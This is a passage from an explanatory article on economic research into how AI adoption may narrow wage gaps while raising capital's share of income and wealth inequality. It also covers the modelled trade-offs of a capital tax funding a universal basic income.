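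This result doesn't directly contradict the UK one, because Doorley and colleagues measure household income after taxes and benefits, including capital income. They measure it one year after the job losses and assume nobody has found new work. But the Irish result shows that AI can harm high earners most and still increase inequality. The Irish exercise seems the better guide to the first few years, when layoffs would matter most.

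Doorley and colleagues also find no clear link in Ireland between income and complementarity, although the very highest scores are more common at the top. They group occupations more broadly and rank people by household income, which may explain why their findings differ from those for the UK. If the Irish pattern is more accurate, complementarity protects high earners less than Rockall and colleagues assume, and the baseline fall of 1.73 points is more plausible than the fall of 0.22.

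### What if people change jobs?

The model also assumes that workers never change sectors. Rockall and colleagues say that their results therefore describe a world where switching is very costly or where governments do nothing to help people retrain. AI still narrows wage gaps in two recent models of the US labour market that drop this assumption.

In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2026) model workers who each have a different mix of skills across 38 types of task. When AI takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the others, which helps people who are better at those and hurts people whose strength was the lost task. They assume that language models automate mostly information processing. Under that assumption, moderate exposure raises wages on average and high exposure lowers them, but the effects vary widely within the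 same occupation. Analytical skills lose value, and since high earners have more of them, the overall effect is "mildly progressive". The effect is small, and average wages change by no more than about 3 percent at any point on the pay scale.

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, find a much larger effect. In their model, workers can learn on the job, and AI can make a task easier as well as speed it up or take it over. When tasks become easier, less skilled people can compete for work that used to be closed to them. In a scenario of moderate AI progress, the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 24 percent, and average wages rise by 28 percent. But less skilled workers have been slower to adopt AI. When the model includes the cost of adopting it, the ratio falls by 15 percent and average wages rise by only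 0.3 percent.

These results support the claim about wages, and they are more convincing together because they arise for different reasons. In the UK model, high earners lose because capital takes over their tasks, while in the US models the outcome depends on which skills lose their value. But neither US model can test the claim about wealth. Freund and Mann assume an unlimited supply of capital at a fixed price, so the return can't rise, and Althoff and Reichardt assume that workers spend everything they earn.

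Rockall and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only existing occupations, so they may understate the benefits to workers from new kinds of work. They note that nobody could have predicted social media managers or app developers before the internet. Spilimbergo expects most of the medium- and long-term change to come from some sectors growing and others shrinking, but models like this one hold the mix of sectors fixed. It is hard to say whether new jobs would raise or lower inequality. They would probably slow the shift of income to capital, but they could be well paid or badly paid.

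### What the data show so far

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues studied jobs exposed to AI in US firms between 2010 and 2023. They used résumés to identify what each firm was using AI for, and matched those uses to the tasks in each occupation. As in the UK, well-paid jobs were the most exposed. An occupation's share of a firm's employment fell when AI could do more of its tasks. But it fell less if the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could spend their time on the rest.

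Hampole and colleagues found that within firms, employment in highly exposed jobs near the 90th percentile of pay fell by about 3.1 percent relative to the least exposed jobs. However, firms that adopted AI grew faster and already employed more people in these well-paid, exposed jobs. Overall, the jobs' share of US employment rose slightly. The findings confirm that AI replaces tasks in high earners' jobs, but not that this reduces demand for high earners. The data cover employment, not wages, and mostly predate generative AI.

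More recent wage data fit the prediction only in part. Edlich and Slok found slower wage growth in exposed US occupations, as should happen with displacement, but the slowdown hit the lowest earners hardest, which would widen wage gaps. This could be an early effect that later reverses, since the UK model describes an economy that has had decades to adjust. Low earners in exposed jobs, such as clerks and call-centre staff, may also have less protection than the averages for each income percentile suggest.

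## How firms' choices and a capital tax change the result

The results so far depend on the assumption that firms use capital for every task it can do. Real firms compare costs, and where labour is cheap they may keep paying people for work that a machine could do. In the second half of their 2025 paper, Rockall and colleagues let firms choose on this basis, an approach economists call endogenous adoption. This also lets them study policy, because a tax can slow the spread of AI only in a model where firms have a choice.

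### When capital is cheaper than labour

Rockall and colleagues build on a 2022 model by Drozd, Taschereau-Dumouchel and Tavares, in which each task has a level of complexity, q. Every task takes the same amount of labour, but the capital it needs rises with the cube of q. Capital is therefore cheaper for simple tasks and labour is cheaper for complex ones. The two cost the same at a threshold:

q* = (w ÷ R)^(1/3)

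Here w is the wage, adjusted for labour productivity, and R is the cost of a unit of capital. Firms use capital for tasks below q* and people for the rest. Wages differ between sectors, so the threshold q* does too.

AI reduces the capital a task needs, but firms have to pay to adopt it. They make two decisions for each task:

- **How intensively to adopt.** The firm chooses an intensity, n, such as how powerful an AI model to use, and pays b × n. Each extra unit of n saves less than the one before, so the firm stops when another unit would cost more than it saves. Complex tasks justify a higher n because they need more capital to begin with.
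- **Whether to adopt at all.** The firm compares the cost at the best n with the cost of doing without AI. The simplest tasks are already so cheap to automate that AI isn't worth buying, and the most complex ones are still cheaper to leave to people. Firms adopt AI for the tasks in between.

For a sector that adopts, the threshold becomes:

q* = b^(−B/3) × (w ÷ R)^((1 + B)/3)

B, the benefit of adoption, is proportional to the sector's exposure, so it is about four times as high at the 90th percentile of income as at the 10th.

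Suppose b falls by 80 percent, from 1 to 0.2, while w and R stay fixed. A firm with w ÷ R = 1 had nothing to gain from adopting at the old price. If B is 0.2, its threshold now rises from 1 to 0.2^(−0.2/3), or about 1.11. The table adds a lower B and a firm with cheaper labour:

| Rise in the threshold | Expensive labour (w ÷ R = 1) | Cheap labour (w ÷ R = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit (B = 0.2) | 11.3% | 6.3% |
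| Low benefit (B = 0.05) | 2.7% | 1.5% |

Halving the wage nearly halves the effect, because replacing cheap labour saves less money. Earlier automation was best at low-paid work, but AI is best at highly paid work, so a high B and a high wage tend to occur in the same sectors.

### A larger shift of income to capital

Rockall and colleagues assume that the cost of adopting AI falls by 80 percent between 2014 and 2048, as the quality-adjusted price of industrial robots did in the UK between 1980 and 2014. The results are:

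| Change | Automation, firms choose | AI, fixed adoption | AI, firms choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share (points) | +5.5 | +5.5 | +10.2 |
| Output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +20.7% |
| Wage Gini (points) | +2.16 | −1.73 | −3.91 |
| Wealth Gini (points) | +6.92 | +7.18 | +13.67 |
| Mean wages | +0.1% | +0.2% | −0.5% |

Giving firms a choice barely changes the results for automation, because Rockall and colleagues chose the model's settings to reproduce the historical rise in the capital share. With AI, it nearly doubles the rises in the capital share and wealth inequality. Low earners gain more and high earners lose more, but average pay still hardly changes.

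Productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by only 1.7 percent, compared with 1.4 percent when adoption is fixed. Most of the extra growth therefore comes from using more capital, which makes output sensitive to anything that raises the cost of capital.

The wage result probably overstates how much the gap would narrow, because it leaves out complementarity, which removed most of the narrowing in the fixed-adoption version. The assumed 80 percent fall in costs is also a guess, since robot prices are a loose guide to what firms will pay to install AI and reorganise work around it. Rockall and colleagues get similar results when they start the AI scenario from 1980 conditions, but this doesn't test the fall in costs. If adoption stays expensive, the capital share and wealth inequality will rise less.

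### A 15 percent tax on capital

Rockall and colleagues then add a tax that raises firms' cost of capital from R to 1.15 × R. The government shares out the revenue equally among households as a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment with no conditions. They compare each economy with the same economy without the tax, after the technology has spread:

| Change caused by the tax | Automation | AI |
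|---|---|---|
| Wage Gini before the UBI (points) | −0.34 | +0.70 |
| Wage Gini after the UBI (points) | −3.83 | −3.44 |
| Wealth Gini (points) | −2.12 | −3.74 |
| Capital share (points) | −0.80 | −1.60 |
| Output | −15.5% | −26.9% |
| Mean wages | −8.7% | −11.8% |

Under AI, the tax raises revenue worth 5.6 percent of pre-tax GDP and reverses just over a quarter of the rise in the wealth Gini. Before the UBI, the tax makes wages more unequal. Firms adopt less AI in highly paid jobs, so low earners miss some of the growth that would have raised their pay. The UBI more than compensates the poorest for this, but the average worker is worse off even after receiving it.

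The tax lowers output by more than AI raises it. If output is 100 without AI or the tax, AI raises it to 120.7 and the tax then lowers it to about 88.

Rockall and colleagues conclude that the losses in output and productivity are "nearly twice as large" for AI as for automation. That is roughly right for output, where the loss is 1.7 times as large, but it poorly describes the loss in mean wages, which is only 1.4 times as large.

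### Is the cost really that high?

Slower adoption can explain only a small part of the loss. The tax reverses 1.6 points of the 10.2-point rise in the capital share, which would proportionally lower output by about 3 percent. Rockall and colleagues attribute the rest to misallocation, because the tax leads even firms that don't use AI to use too little capital.

A textbook calculation gives a rough idea of how much this should cost. In a simple economy where savers supply any amount of capital at a fixed return, and capital's share of income is a:

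output with the tax ÷ output without it = 1.15^(−a/(1 − a))

The model's capital share is about 36 percent in 1980 and reaches roughly 50 percent after AI. With a = 0.5, output falls by 13 percent. Adding 3 percent for slower adoption keeps the total far below 26.9 percent. Savers in the model also respond less to the return than this calculation assumes, so owners of capital would absorb some of the tax, which should make the loss smaller.

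The paper's appendix suggests a possible reason for the difference. In its formulas, the tax reduces both the amount of capital and a separate productivity term, which may count some of the damage twice. The appendix and the main text also differ on how the tax affects the decision to adopt, so it is hard to tell which formulas produced the results. The 26.9 percent figure may well be too high. The finding that the tax causes a larger loss under AI is more robust. An economy that relies more on capital loses more by taxing it, and the textbook loss for automation is only about 9 percent.

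The size of the loss also depends on how savers respond. Rockall and colleagues vary that response in their fixed-adoption scenario but not in the tax simulation. A tax takes more from capital owners and does less harm to output if people save almost as much when returns fall, but it does more harm if they can easily move their money abroad.

They also test only one tax rate and one use of the money. They write that a progressive tax on wages wouldn't distort the return on capital, but wouldn't address the gap in capital income. A wealth tax would slow adoption much as their capital tax does, and modelling the differences would require households with different assets, returns and business skills. They say a full analysis of the best tax is beyond the paper's scope. The simulation therefore shows that taxing capital has a drawback, but it doesn't establish the right rate or whether another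 tax would do better.

### The debate on taxing capital

In October 2026 Georgieva warned that AI could tilt the economy towards capital and away from labour, and called it a "slow-moving tsunami" (The Irish Times, *‘A slow-moving tsunami’*, 2026). Such a shift would also threaten government revenue, because rich countries tax labour more heavily than capital. In an IMF staff note, *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2024) find that average tax rates on the two were similar in the early 1980s, but that by 2018 the rate on labour was almost 10 percentage points higher.

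Brollo and colleagues recommend stronger general taxes on capital income, including capital gains and excess profits. They oppose a special tax on AI because it would be hard to define, easy to avoid by moving the AI abroad, and likely to slow productivity growth. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts similar doubts in the earlier debate about taxing robots. Brollo and colleagues instead want governments to reconsider tax breaks that favour labour-replacing software over other investments, such as those in Germany and the United States. They also think a universal payment is premature, because existing safety nets in most rich countries protect people at lower cost.

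They make an exception for a temporary automation tax that pays for unemployment benefits. In their simulations, this can leave people better off if losing a job is harmful enough, because the tax slows layoffs. Rockall and colleagues' model can't show this benefit because nobody in it becomes unemployed.

Whether the advice to tax capital more heavily conflicts with the 26.9 percent loss depends on which part of the return the government taxes. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, distinguish the normal return, which is the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile, from rents, which are anything above it, such as monopoly profits. Taxing rents doesn't discourage investment, but Rockall and colleagues' tax does because it raises the cost of every unit of capital.

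*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a related result for a tax on profits. If a firm keeps 85 percent of its profit, the choice that earned the most before the tax still earns the most after it, so the firm automates just as much. The paper treats this as a failing because it aims to reduce excessive automation, but the same result is an advantage for a government that wants revenue without losing output. In practice, though, rents are hard to identify, since a high profit may be a reward for taking a risk.

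Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax consumption. In their model, a government can replace any tax on the normal return with higher consumption taxes and leave everyone at least as well off. Taxing the normal return becomes useful if evasion or other practical problems limit consumption taxes. It becomes the main source of revenue only if AI systems absorb a growing share of what the economy produces.

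Other economists study which workers gain and lose from AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) considers taxing workers whom AI helps in order to compensate those it replaces. The necessary tax rate rises and then falls as AI becomes more productive. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find that governments should subsidise AI at first, because it narrows the gap between office and manual pay, then tax it once office workers consider switching to manual jobs. This fits Rockall and colleagues' finding that taxing capital makes wages more unequal before the UBI.

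The same three economists are more favourable to a UBI funded by capital taxes in a later survey, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). They consider a future in which AI can do all essential work, so nearly all income goes to capital. Only policies that share out capital or its returns can then do much to reduce inequality. But they deliberately leave out how households respond to taxes, so they can't measure the loss of output that dominates Rockall and colleagues' results.

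The survey's other preferred policy is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of capital income that they can't sell. This would reduce wealth inequality directly. Korinek and Lockwood also support broad ownership of AI companies as a way to avoid taxing the normal return. But if the government requires firms to hand over shares, investors may expect it to do so again and invest less, much as they would under a tax. If it buys the shares, it needs revenue from somewhere else.
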